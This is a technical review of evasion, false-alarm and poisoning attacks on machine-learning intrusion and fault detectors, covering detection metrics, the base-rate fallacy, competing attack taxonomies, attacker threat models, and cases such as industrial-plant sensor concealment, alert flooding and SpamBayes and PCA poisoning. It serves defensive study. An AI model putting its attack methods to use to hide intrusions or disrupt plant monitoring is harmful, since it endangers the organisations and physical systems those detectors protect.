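# Evasion and availability attacks on machine-learning intrusion and fault detectors: definitions, threat models and defences

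## What a detector does and why its two kinds of error matter

Intrusion detection monitors a computer system or network for signs that someone is attacking it or breaking the rules for its use. Fault detection checks sensor readings from machinery, such as a pump, a turbine or a production line, for signs that a part is failing for reasons other than an attack. Both involve far more data than people can read, so organisations leave the first check to software, and increasingly to machine-learning models, which learn their rules from example data instead of getting them from a programmer.

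The software can run in several places. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes network-based systems, which inspect the traffic passing a point such as an organisation's border firewall, and host-based systems, which run on a single machine and monitor its logs, running programs and file changes. A third setting is industrial plants, where computers open valves and start pumps, so an intruder can do physical damage. NIST warns that plants become more vulnerable as they connect their control systems to business networks and allow remote access.

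A detector scores each input, or each moment in time, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The input may be one network connection, one log entry, or one second of readings from a plant. In some organisations an analyst then investigates the alarm. In others the system responds automatically. Scarfone and Mell's examples include ending the user's session, blocking the account or network address behind it, and cutting off all access to the machine under attack.

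### False positives, false negatives and precision

Ground truth is whether the activity is in fact harmful or faulty. A detector can be wrong about it in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm on harmless activity. A false negative is harmful activity that raises no alarm. Lowering the detector's threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Every real detector makes both by accident, and an attacker can cause either on purpose.

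Let TP and FP be the numbers of true and false alarms, and let FN and TN be the numbers of harmful and harmless inputs that raise no alarm. Then:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The detection rate is also called recall, and the false negative rate is one minus recall. Many papers report a single figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by all harmless activity, whereas precision depends on how the number of false alarms compares with the number of true alarms. A detector can therefore have a very low false positive rate and still have very poor precision.

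### Learning from attacks or learning from normal operation

A classifier trains on examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless, and its score measures roughly how much a new input resembles the attacks. It tends to do well on the kinds of attack in its training data and worse on new ones. Older signature-based systems, which compare activity with a list of known patterns, have this weakness to a greater degree. In an example from Scarfone and Mell, a signature for an infected attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same malware when it is renamed "freepics2.exe".

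An anomaly detector trains only on records of normal operation and scores new records by how far they are from normal. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, call this a popular strategy in research on network intrusion. The detector needs no examples of attacks, so it suits a plant, where attacks and serious faults are too rare to provide many. It can also catch new kinds of attack.

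Much unusual activity is harmless. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job does not run during the training period, its next run will probably raise an alarm. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) point out in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* that a system can be very accurate at finding anomalies and still be unreliable at finding malicious activity. An operator also cannot tell from an anomaly alone whether to call the security team or the repair crew.

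### The usual design: an LSTM, its residuals and a running sum

Traffic, logs and sensor readings arrive in order, and the order matters. An open inflow valve is normal while a tank is filling but suspicious once it is full. So researchers often build anomaly detectors on a sequence model, whose output at each step depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A common choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that carries an internal memory from step to step.

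Much of this research uses one testbed, the Secure Water Treatment plant (SWaT) in Singapore, a small working water-purification plant with six stages. Its public dataset contains 51 sensor and actuator values for every second of seven days of normal running, followed by four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an LSTM on the 496,800 normal records, following a design that earlier researchers had tried on the plant's first stage.

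Every second, their LSTM takes the last 12 seconds of data and predicts the next values. The detector then computes the residual $r_t$, the difference between the predicted and observed values. The residuals stay small while the plant runs normally, because the model has learned how levels, flows and valves move together. If somebody switches on a pump that should be off, the readings no longer match the predictions and the residuals grow.

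A threshold on single residuals would work badly, since one noisy reading could raise an alarm while a small persistent error might never do so. The detector therefore accumulates residuals over time with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) count among the traditional methods of statistical process control, the monitoring of industrial processes with simple running statistics. In its simplest form, for one sensor and starting from $S_0 = 0$, the rule is

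$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - \kappa)$$

and the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero when $S_t$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The constant $\kappa$ is an allowance: the amount of error per step that counts as ordinary noise. Residuals below it pull the sum down towards zero, and residuals above it push the sum up.

Suppose $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2$. Residuals of 0.2 or 0.3 keep the sum at zero. A single spike of 1.5 raises it to 1.0, but the quiet readings that follow bring it back down without an alarm. A steady residual of 1.0 adds 0.5 at every step and takes the sum past 2 at the fifth. In general, a constant residual $r$ above $\kappa$ raises an alarm after a little more than $\tau/(r-\kappa)$ steps, and a constant residual at or below $\kappa$ never raises one.

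Published detectors differ in how they sum errors. Jia and colleagues keep two sums for each sensor, one for upward errors and one for downward errors, each with its own limit. For one tank-level sensor the limits are 50 and −2, so the detector tolerates far more accumulated error in one direction than in the other. The detector in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) uses windows of 100 time steps, subtracts each sensor's typical error, and sums the remainder over the last ten steps only. *Deep anomaly detection for industrial systems*, a fault-detection case study, also trains a model on normal behaviour, on the assumption that the gaps between model and measurement grow when equipment is faulty. Its test data come from the same water plant.

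Results from such tests need careful interpretation. Jia and colleagues used the labelled attack data to set each sensor's limit at the lowest peak of the sum that coincided with an attack. An operator of a real plant has no such labels in advance and would probably choose a worse limit. Zizzo and colleagues found that during the four test days some sensors, including one for water conductivity, drifted well outside their range in the training week with no attack to explain it. A detector monitoring those sensors would raise false alarms, so the researchers kept only the flow and level sensors, the pumps and the valves, which had drifted much less.

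### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The most important fact about these errors is one of arithmetic. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Its detection rate is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.001, so it catches nine intrusion events in ten and raises an alarm on only one harmless event in a thousand. On an average day:

| | Intrusion | Harmless | Total |
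|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 |
| No alarm | 2 | about 998,980 | about 998,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 18 out of about 1,018 alarms, or about 1.8%. An analyst working through them will open about 55 false alarms for each real one. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The detector classifies about 99.9% of all events correctly, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy of 99.998%.

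People who look at the two good rates and expect good alarms are committing the base-rate fallacy: they leave out how rare intrusions are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked the problem out for this field with Bayes' theorem. Writing $p$ for the share of events that are intrusions, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false positive rate,

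$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

When $p$ is 20 in a million, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $F$ is tiny. In the example, raising the detection rate from 0.9 to 1.0 increases precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead increases it to about 15%.

Axelsson's figures came from an imagined site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, which gives the same $p$. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. With a detection rate of 0.7 and the same false positive rate, 58% are real. When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, all the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few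 other systems, including the best one in a large US military evaluation, came close to meeting it. Those tests are old and used simulated traffic or a handful of programs, so their figures mean little now. The calculation still holds, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, names the base rate as a primary cause of alert fatigue, the state in which analysts have more alarms than they can properly judge.

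The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson grouped log records in tens, so a false positive rate of 0.001 meant 100 false alarms a day. The example above scores every record separately, so the same rate means 1,000. A detector that scores a plant once a second makes 86,400 judgements a day and would raise about 86 false alarms at that rate.

Test data can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, detected 31 of the 36 SWaT attacks with three false positives, a precision of 91% if one counts whole attacks. But the test included nine attacks a day. Three false alarms in four days is roughly 270 a year, so a plant attacked once a year would get about 270 false alarms and at most one real one. Three events give only a rough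 yearly rate, and a better model or a stricter threshold would lower it, but the drop in precision from 91% to well under 1% is too large to be due to the small sample or the choice of model and threshold.

### What each error costs

A missed intrusion lets the intruder do what they came to do, which in an office network may be stealing data. For the water plant, Jia and colleagues list the physical effects of particular manipulations: opening the inflow valve at the wrong moment can make a tank overflow, running a second pump alongside the first can burst a pipe, and a false level reading that rises by a millimetre a second can drain the tank and damage its pump. A missed fault can cause similar harm without an attacker.

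Someone has to look at each false alarm, which leaves less time for the next one. The lasting damage is to trust. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms and turned to studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most people have lost all faith in a warning device by the time half its alarms are false. At a precision of 1.8%, about 98% of alarms are false. Staff may well leave a real alarm unread in such a stream, which has the same result as a false negative.

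When a machine responds without waiting for a person, each false alarm immediately blocks a legitimate user or cuts off a working server. The harm can be worse in an industrial plant. IoT Worlds, a trade site, gives the example of an automatic response that disconnects an operator's control screen in the middle of a shift, which may stop production or make the process unsafe. Operators can protect themselves by ignoring the detector, but *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that this makes the system useless, while acting on every signal is costly because so many are false.

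## Evasion and availability attacks defined, and where taxonomies disagree

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a detector miss harmful activity, and in a false-alarm attack, the attacker makes it raise an alarm on harmless activity. Detectors also make both errors by accident, so an error counts as an attack only if the attacker did something to cause it. If an intruder happens to use a kind of intrusion that the detector has never been able to recognise, the result is a false negative but not an evasion attack.

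Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe an evasion of stide, a detector that monitors a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) for short sequences that never occur in normal running. Researchers rewrote exploits of two standard programs so that they achieved the same result through different calls. Every sequence of calls short enough to fit in the detector's window now also occurred in normal running, so stide raised no alarm. As an example of an availability attack, Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a detector to mistake legitimate sales traffic to a competitor's web shop for intrusions and automatically block it.

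The merchant never has to break into anything, whereas evasion makes sense only when there is some harm to hide. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses "attack" for an action against the learning system and "intrusion" for an action against the computers behind it. Many other researchers use "attack" for both.

### Availability of what?

Computer security usually classifies harms by the property the victim loses. Integrity means that systems and data remain correct, and availability means that authorized users can use them when they need to. "Evasion" instead names a way of getting past a detector, so pairing it with "availability" invites confusion. Taxonomies add to the confusion by applying "availability" to different things.

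In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues define integrity and availability in terms of the protected system. A security classifier's integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and its availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, which account for most of the harm to the defender. Availability attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives", and most of the harm then comes from those false positives.

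The 2010 taxonomy also classifies attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data, and by whether the target is one particular input or a broad class of them. The three distinctions give eight kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues found few published examples of attackers causing denial of service through a learning component without influencing its training. They suspected that an attacker who could not influence training would find easier ways to deny service.

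Their 2006 paper used a different test. It defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable", so the detector itself becomes unavailable. The 2010 paper dropped this wording, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues returned to it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Three of them had also co-written both earlier papers.

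The sensible reading of the test is that there must be enough errors, of either kind, to make the detector useless. Taken literally, the test would exclude a detector that raises an alarm on every input, which is unusable but makes no false negatives. Huang and colleagues do not follow the literal test themselves. A few lines after stating it, they describe an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter rejects benign inputs, and their main example is an attack that makes the spam filter SpamBayes reject ordinary mail.

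NIST's current scheme is set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025), which shares its title with the 2011 paper. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to an AI system's services. An integrity violation forces the system to work against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the adversary wants. Integrity therefore now refers to the model's own predictions rather than the protected assets, and NIST classifies evasion as an integrity violation.

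Vassilev and colleagues list several ways of corrupting the model or its training data under availability, along with energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down with inputs that require heavy computation. They have no availability entry for an attacker who leaves the model unchanged and sends it inputs that set off false alarms. They also classify poisoning, the corruption of training data, partly by how general the damage is, so a spam filter that learns to reject ordinary mail and a plant detector that learns to miss real attacks both appear under availability. Under the 2010 definitions, the plant case would be an integrity attack.

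*ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, mostly avoids the problem by naming what the adversary does. "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015) covers crafted data that a model fails to identify correctly, for instance to get past malware detection or network scanning. "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" (AML.T0046) covers junk inputs that increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting wrong results. Newer wording extends this entry to AI agents, where an attacker can waste reviewers' time with excessive low-severity events or actions that need human approval.

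MITRE's catalogue also grades the evidence for each technique, marking evasion "Realized" and chaff data "Feasible". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Realized" means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident, and "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting. These grades are weak evidence of how often intruders attack detectors in either way, because the evasion entry also covers deepfakes that fool identity checks, and a victim may never recognise a burst of false alarms as an attack.

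MITRE uses the name "Erode AI Model Integrity" for adversarial inputs that degrade a model's performance until the organisation loses confidence in it and spends time and money on repairs or on doing the work by hand. The name can mislead, because this is close to what Huang and colleagues mean by an availability attack.

### Cases that divide the definitions

An attacker can alter a harmless input at run time just enough to push its score over the detector's threshold. Barreno and colleagues (2010) classify this as an availability attack because it produces a false positive. Under NIST's definition, it is evasion and therefore an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example there as an input that the attacker can move into any class of their choosing, which includes "malicious", although their malware and phishing examples all involve malicious inputs being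 classified as benign. One could still argue that enough such false positives violate availability, since people who receive mostly false alarms no longer have reliable access to the detector's output.

The number of errors matters even more under the 2011 wording, because a single false alarm leaves the detector usable even if the automatic response cuts off the only server through which a company takes orders. The 2006 paper partly allowed for this, since its table of attacks includes errors that make the system unusable for one person or service. The merchant's attack on a competitor fits that description but would not meet a test applied only to the detector as a whole.

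Harmless activity can also match an attack signature exactly. The signature for "freepics.exe" in Scarfone and Mell's guide would match any harmless file with that name. Calling this an integrity violation in NIST's sense is a stretch, because the detector followed its rule and arguably did not malfunction. Judged against ground truth, however, the alarm is false because the file is harmless.

Barreno and colleagues describe a harder case. An attacker could forge intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host, causing an intrusion prevention system that blocks the source of any intrusion to block that host. If the forged traffic contains working exploits, the detector identifies every intrusion correctly and is wrong only about the sender. In their similar example of a flooded inbox, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge campaign, and the victim's inbox fills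 with bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints. None of these is spam, so a filter that lets them through makes no error. Both cases are denials of service without false positives, which the 2010 definition allows for only through the word "usually".

An alarm flood can hide an intrusion that the detector has caught, which gives the intruder the same benefit as evading the detector. The site in the base-rate example has about 1,018 alarms a day, 18 of them real. If an attacker sends harmless traffic that sets off 9,000 more, the detection rate stays at 0.9, but precision falls from 1.8% to about 0.18%. Staff who can open a few hundred alarms a day will probably miss the one for the intrusion.

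Several taxonomies describe this route. Huang and colleagues point out that people whose legitimate mail keeps landing in the spam folder are likely to switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. The 2006 paper makes the same point about administrators who disable an intrusion detector. MITRE notes that adversaries may use disruptive techniques as cover for a breach of confidentiality. An incident can therefore use the method of an availability attack for the purpose of an integrity attack.

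NIST counts inputs that slow a model as availability attacks, even though they delay its answers without making them wrong. MITRE has an entry for denial of AI service and another for "sponge examples", which are inputs that maximise a model's energy use and decision time. The 2010 paper describes an early version, in which an attacker sends many images to a mail filter. Searching images for advertisements takes much longer than filtering text, so the images could delay or even block other mail. None of these is an availability attack by the 2011 test, because they don't cause errors.

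The effect of a slow detector on an organisation depends on how it is installed. If traffic has to wait for the detector's decision, legitimate users are held up, much as they would be by false alarms. If traffic passes through while the detector is still working, an intruder may finish the attack before the alarm is raised.

Power-grid engineers use "availability attack" in yet another sense. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from many redundant measurements. *A Deep Learning based Detection Method for Combined Integrity-Availability Cyber Attacks* (Xu and Teng, 2020) gives a simplified linear model, $z = Hx + e$, where $z$ is the vector of measurements, $x$ is the state, $H$ describes the grid and $e$ is noise. The centre computes an estimate $\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm when the residual $\|z - H\hat{x}\|_2^2$ reaches a threshold.

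An attacker who knows $H$ can shift the estimate by any error $c$ by adding $a = Hc$ to the measurements. The measurements implied by the estimate also shift by $Hc$, so the residual does not change. The operators then have a wrong estimate of the grid's state and get no alarm. This false data is the integrity part of the combined attack.

The availability half of the attack withholds other measurements. Xu and Teng regard this as much easier than falsifying data, because it takes only a failed sensor, not detailed knowledge of the grid. In their setup, the attacker never withholds measurements that carry the false data or that the control centre needs to compute an estimate. The gaps are meant to mislead the detector by breaking the relationships between measurements that it relies on, and they could have come from an ordinary malfunction. The attack therefore makes the detector's input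 unavailable so that harmful activity raises no alarm.

### The working definitions

From here on, an evasion attack means changing harmful activity, or the data describing it, so that the detector raises no alarm. A false-alarm attack means making a detector raise alarms on harmless activity, so that the detector or the response to it stops being useful. Alert flooding is a false-alarm attack that uses the volume of alarms to target the people or systems that handle them. This report uses "availability attack" only for the wider class, or when describing how others use the term.

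Both definitions depend on what counts as harmful, which is harder to judge when the sender is hostile. If someone sends a packet only to trigger an alarm, an analyst could reasonably call the alarm correct because the sender has malicious intent. A workable test is whether the activity would do harm if no detector were running. By this test, an alarm about a non-working copy of an exploit is false. If the exploit works but comes from a forged address, the alarm is true and the mistake is blocking that address.

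The test also works in a plant. If someone tampers only with the detector's copy of a sensor reading, the pumps run as before, so any alarm that follows is false. The same change to the reading that controls the pumps can drain a tank. But the test classes some hostile probing as harmless, even though most operators would want to know about it.

Applied to the cases above, the definitions give these names:

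| What the attacker does | What the detector does | What the operator suffers | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a harmless input slightly | Raises a false alarm | Wasted work or a wrongful block | False-alarm attack |
| Sends harmless traffic that matches a signature | Raises a false alarm | Wasted work or a wrongful block | False-alarm attack |
| Forges the origin of a working exploit | Raises a true alarm | A block on an innocent host | Neither; the response is at fault |
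| Sets off thousands of alarms during an intrusion | Raises many false alarms and perhaps a true one | An intrusion that staff overlook | Alert flooding |
| Sends inputs that take long to process | Answers late | Stalled traffic or a late warning | Energy-latency attack |
| Falsifies some measurements and withholds others | Raises no alarm | An attack that nobody notices | Evasion attack |

The columns need to stay separate because neither mechanism nor effect determines the other. MITRE notes in its entry on crafted adversarial data that modified inputs can cause misclassification, missed detections or very high energy use, depending on what the adversary wants. Conversely, an intrusion can go unnoticed because the intruder disguised it, staff had too many alarms to review, or the detector responded too late.

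A defence usually counters the mechanism of an attack, so it may not stop another attack with the same effect. For example, a model that withstands small changes to its inputs does nothing about false alarms caused by harmless files whose names match a signature. Similarly, a detector that does well against the "availability attack" in Xu and Teng's paper has coped with missing measurements, which is little evidence of how many false alarms an attacker could make it raise.

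## What each attacker needs: access, knowledge and constraints

A detector is part of the computing infrastructure it protects, so the people it should catch can attack it too. *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems* (Corona, Giacinto and Roli, 2013) starts from that observation, and its taxonomy of attack tactics describes weaknesses at several levels of abstraction. The level largely determines how much access an attacker needs. Anyone with an internet connection can send a packet past a border detector, but only someone who controls the detector's software can directly change the numbers its model receives.

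A threat model lists what an attacker wants, can change, knows and has to avoid. The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Evasion attack | False-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful activity raises no alarm | Harmless activity raises alarms until the detector or the response to it stops being useful |
| Own traffic | Has to do harm and look normal | Has to look like an attack and need do nothing |
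| Other people's traffic | Of little use except as cover | Useful if the attacker can alter it, or teach the detector to reject it |
| Sensor channels | Often several, which must agree with one another | Possibly one, which must disagree with the rest |
| Logs | Traces of the intrusion must resemble ordinary work | Harmless actions that look suspicious are enough |
| Training data | Teaches the detector that the planned attack is normal | Teaches the detector that harmless activity is an attack |
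| Knowledge of the model | What passes as normal | One thing that reliably raises an alarm |
| Main constraint | The harm must survive the disguise | Staff must not be able to dismiss the alarms in bulk |
| Exposure | A single alarm may end the operation | Alarms are expected, but their source must stay hidden |

### Keeping the harm intact

Most of these differences arise because the evader's activity has to do damage while staying undetected. The false-alarm attacker needs no working exploit and expects staff to notice the alarms.

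*SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on network detectors, gives an example of how easily changing an attack to evade detection can break it. Slowloris ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping each one alive with an occasional packet. In the example, packets on one connection arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. An evasion algorithm changes the shortest and longest gaps to produce three variants, all of which might fool a model. Gaps of 22 to 28 seconds still work. With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, the server closes the connection during a gap longer than 30 seconds, so the traffic is harmless. The third variant is impossible because its shortest gap, 26 seconds, is longer than its longest, 24 seconds.

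A false-alarm attacker also has to send packets that can exist, but doesn't care whether the server closes the connection. The harmless variant would work for them if the detector still classified it as Slowloris.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, distinguish changes to the traffic itself (the problem space) from changes to the numbers a detector computes from it (the feature space). If a detector uses connection duration, a researcher can enter a larger number, but an intruder has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses, then make sure that it still works and sets off no other defence. Changing the number directly would require control of the detector's own software, and an intruder with that much control has easier options. Most of the attacks in their survey, which runs to March 2021,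 worked in the feature space, so their success rates probably overstate what a real intruder could achieve.

### What the attacker can find out

Apruzzese and colleagues consider an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay undetected. Besides the depth of manipulation, they examine how much power this intruder could have over the training data, the feature set (the quantities the model uses), the trained model, and feedback on its decisions.

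An attacker is unlikely to have full (white-box) knowledge of the model, because the detector runs on a well-protected machine and the vendor of a commercial product may hide its workings even from the organisation that bought it. An attacker may realistically know some of the features, because network detectors tend to measure similar things and an expert can guess many of them. In the most realistic attacks, the intruder changes real traffic, knows some of the features, cannot reach the training data and gets no feedback.

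Attackers get little feedback because only administrators see the alarms, and because every test input is suspicious traffic that may itself alert someone. An intruder can spread the tests over weeks, but this makes the operation longer and more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three other ways to get feedback: watching which connections an automatic response cuts off, reading the detector's logs or console, and buying the same commercial product to experiment on. The phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser shows how useful full feedback can be. Every user has a copy, so researchers could test as many web pages as they liked, and they reduced one phishing page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

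elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed evasion research published since 2022 and are similarly sceptical. Outsiders cannot see a network detector's output, so they cannot use methods that depend on querying it. They can make blind changes, which give inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite a collaboration between academics and industry that could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients, the calculations behind many published evasion methods.

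Lack of feedback is less of a problem for the false-alarm attacker than for the evader. An evader's failed test may end the operation, whereas a test that raises a false alarm is already a small success. If an automatic response then blocks someone, the attacker has done damage and also knows the attack worked. The false-alarm attacker also needs to know less about the detector, since one input that reliably sets it off is enough. A well-known exploit that every vendor has a signature for is an obvious one to copy. Vendors usually keep their signatures secret, but researchers have worked them out by testing the products. An attacker who knows a signature can avoid matching it to evade detection, or match it deliberately to raise false alarms.

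Huang and colleagues assume a much better-informed attacker, as do Kloft and Laskov (2010) in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Both follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov add that an attacker who can record the traffic an anomaly detector learns from can train a close copy of it. Recording that traffic requires a suitable position on the network, but getting one is still easier than breaking into the detector. Assuming a well-informed attacker is safer when designing a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues' estimates are more useful for judging which attacks are likely, although they rest mostly on reasoning about how organisations run their detectors.

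### Two ways to cause a false alarm

A false-alarm attacker can send harmless data that resembles an attack, or alter harmless data that belongs to someone else.

Sending traffic to trigger alarms takes very little access. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) describes the simplest method, a script that repeatedly scans a target or requests sensitive files to trigger detection rules. This exposes the sender's network address, which an administrator can easily block. The script works better on a machine the attacker has already taken over inside the victim's network, where its alarms can dilute the traces of the real intrusion. Forging the source address also hides the sender, but replies then go to the forged address, so this works only for traffic that needs no reply. Varying the alarms also helps, because an analyst can dismiss a thousand identical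 ones with one filter rule.

An attacker who alters someone else's data needs more access, such as a position on the route between the sender and the detector. Any alarm then points to the innocent sender, and an automatic response blocks that sender instead of the attacker. Encryption only partly protects against this, because many network detectors use summary figures such as a connection's duration, which someone on the route can change by delaying packets without reading them.

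Logs are harder for an evader to disguise than a single connection. Some host-based detectors build a provenance graph, which records how the programs, files and connections on a machine affected one another. An evader has to make the whole chain of actions resemble ordinary work. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents one such detector, reports that older attacks on graph-based models failed on provenance graphs because these have more constraints on structure and timing, but that a later study succeeded by modifying system logs automatically. An intruder can cause a false alarm more easily, since one odd but harmless action on a machine they control may be enough.

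### Which readings the attacker controls in a plant

What an attacker can do in an industrial plant depends largely on whether they can give the detector different readings from those the controller receives. Sensors send their readings to a controller, a small industrial computer that operates the valves and pumps. The controller passes the readings to a supervisory system, from which the detector usually gets its data.

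*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) places the attacker between the controllers and the supervisory system. The process is already in an abnormal state, and the attacker changes the detector's copy of the readings until it looks normal. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) also assumes an attacker who falsifies the detector's input, but this attacker knows neither the physics of the process nor the alarm thresholds.

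In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) consider falsifying a controller's reports less realistic than tampering with sensors when the sensors are spread over a large area and the controllers are in a guarded building. Their attacker replaces or reprograms a sensor, or sends false values along its cable, so the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. Spare sensors help little because they usually share a location, protection and supplier. Erba and colleagues can cite a practical demonstration in which attackers falsified what a controller reported, and they ran their own attacks on a real testbed. Which position an attacker can reach probably varies from plant to plant.

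An evader who alters readings at the sensor sends the same false values to the controller and the detector. These values must mislead the controller enough to cause harm, such as a tank overflow, while staying close enough to the detector's prediction to raise no alarm. An evader who can separately alter the detector's copy can send different values to the controller and the detector.

A false-alarm attacker's position affects whether the alarms are false. A false value at the sensor also reaches the controller, which may open a valve in response, and an alarm about that would be true. The attacker could avoid this by keeping the false water level within the range where the controller does nothing, while making it jump in a way that real water doesn't.

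The number of channels an attacker controls also matters. An attacker who has taken over one controller can change only the readings that pass through it. Erba and colleagues tested replay, in which the attacker tries to hide an abnormal process by feeding the detector old recordings of normal operation. Replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the channels, because the recordings no longer agreed with the untouched readings. An attacker who wants to cause false alarms could create such disagreements on purpose.

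### Attacks on the training data

Normal behaviour changes over time, so operators retrain their detectors. An attacker who can influence the new training data can make the retrained detector miss attacks or faults, or raise false alarms.

How realistic poisoning is depends on how the operator retrains. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that an intruder could rely on it, because an intruder who cannot see the training set cannot know whether their data went into it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) also treats poisoning as less common than evasion in deployed systems, since it needs access to the training pipeline. These objections are weaker for a detector that retrains automatically on the data it has just observed. As Kloft and Laskov point out, the attacker then only needs to send new data, without altering what the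 operator has stored.

The effect of poisoned data depends largely on how they are labelled. A spam filter trains on the attacker's messages as examples of spam, so it becomes more likely to flag harmless messages that resemble them. An anomaly detector treats the data it accepts for training as normal, so the attacker's data widen the range of activity it allows. Poisoning therefore tends to cause false alarms in classifiers and missed attacks in anomaly detectors, though there are exceptions.

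Huang and colleagues demonstrated the false-alarm version on SpamBayes, a mail filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge list of words. When the user marks these messages as spam, the filter raises the score of every word on the list. The scores of rare words rise much more than those of common words, which the filter has already seen many times. A typical message contains several rare words, so legitimate mail goes to the spam folder.

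The experiment began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and the researchers varied the attacker's share of the training set up to 10%. Two of the word lists came from the discussion network Usenet and had 90,000 and 25,000 words. A small share of attack messages made the filter unusable, and 1% of such a set is about 100 messages. A focused version aims to block one expected message, such as a customer's order to a competitor, by sending words that it will probably contain. The researchers tested this on 200 messages with a training inbox of 5,000, assuming the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word. To let spam through by poisoning the filter, an attacker would have needed users to mark spam as legitimate, which Huang and colleagues considered unrealistic.

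Some intrusion detectors write their own signatures from suspicious traffic, and attackers can exploit this for either goal. Autograph, which learns signatures of network worms, first picks out machines that seem infected because they scan the network, then derives blocking rules from their traffic. In an allergy attack, the attacker's machine scans the network to look infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate traffic to a particular service. Autograph learns to block that service's real users, so the attacker causes false alarms on other people's traffic without touching that traffic. The correlated outlier attack has the same goal against Polygraph, which learns signatures for viruses that change their form. The attacker adds irrelevant features to malicious samples, and Polygraph then blocks harmless traffic that has those features.

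The red herring attack on Polygraph lets a virus evade detection. One of Polygraph's learners produces signatures that match only if every listed feature is present. The attacker puts useless features into early copies of the virus, waits until the signature includes them, and then removes them, so later copies no longer match. Kloft and Laskov use "red herring" differently, for junk data that causes false alarms at run time.

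Attackers who gradually poison an anomaly detector are usually also trying to evade it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that monitors traffic volume on the 54 links of Abilene, a US research network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which traffic varies, and treats variation outside them as anomalous. The attacker adds junk traffic, or chaff, along the route they plan to flood later. Volume on that route then varies more, so PCA includes the variation in its model of normal traffic, and the flood stands out less. Over one week of training, chaff that increased average traffic on the links by 10% raised the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. The attacker needed to know only the current traffic at the point where they injected the chaff.

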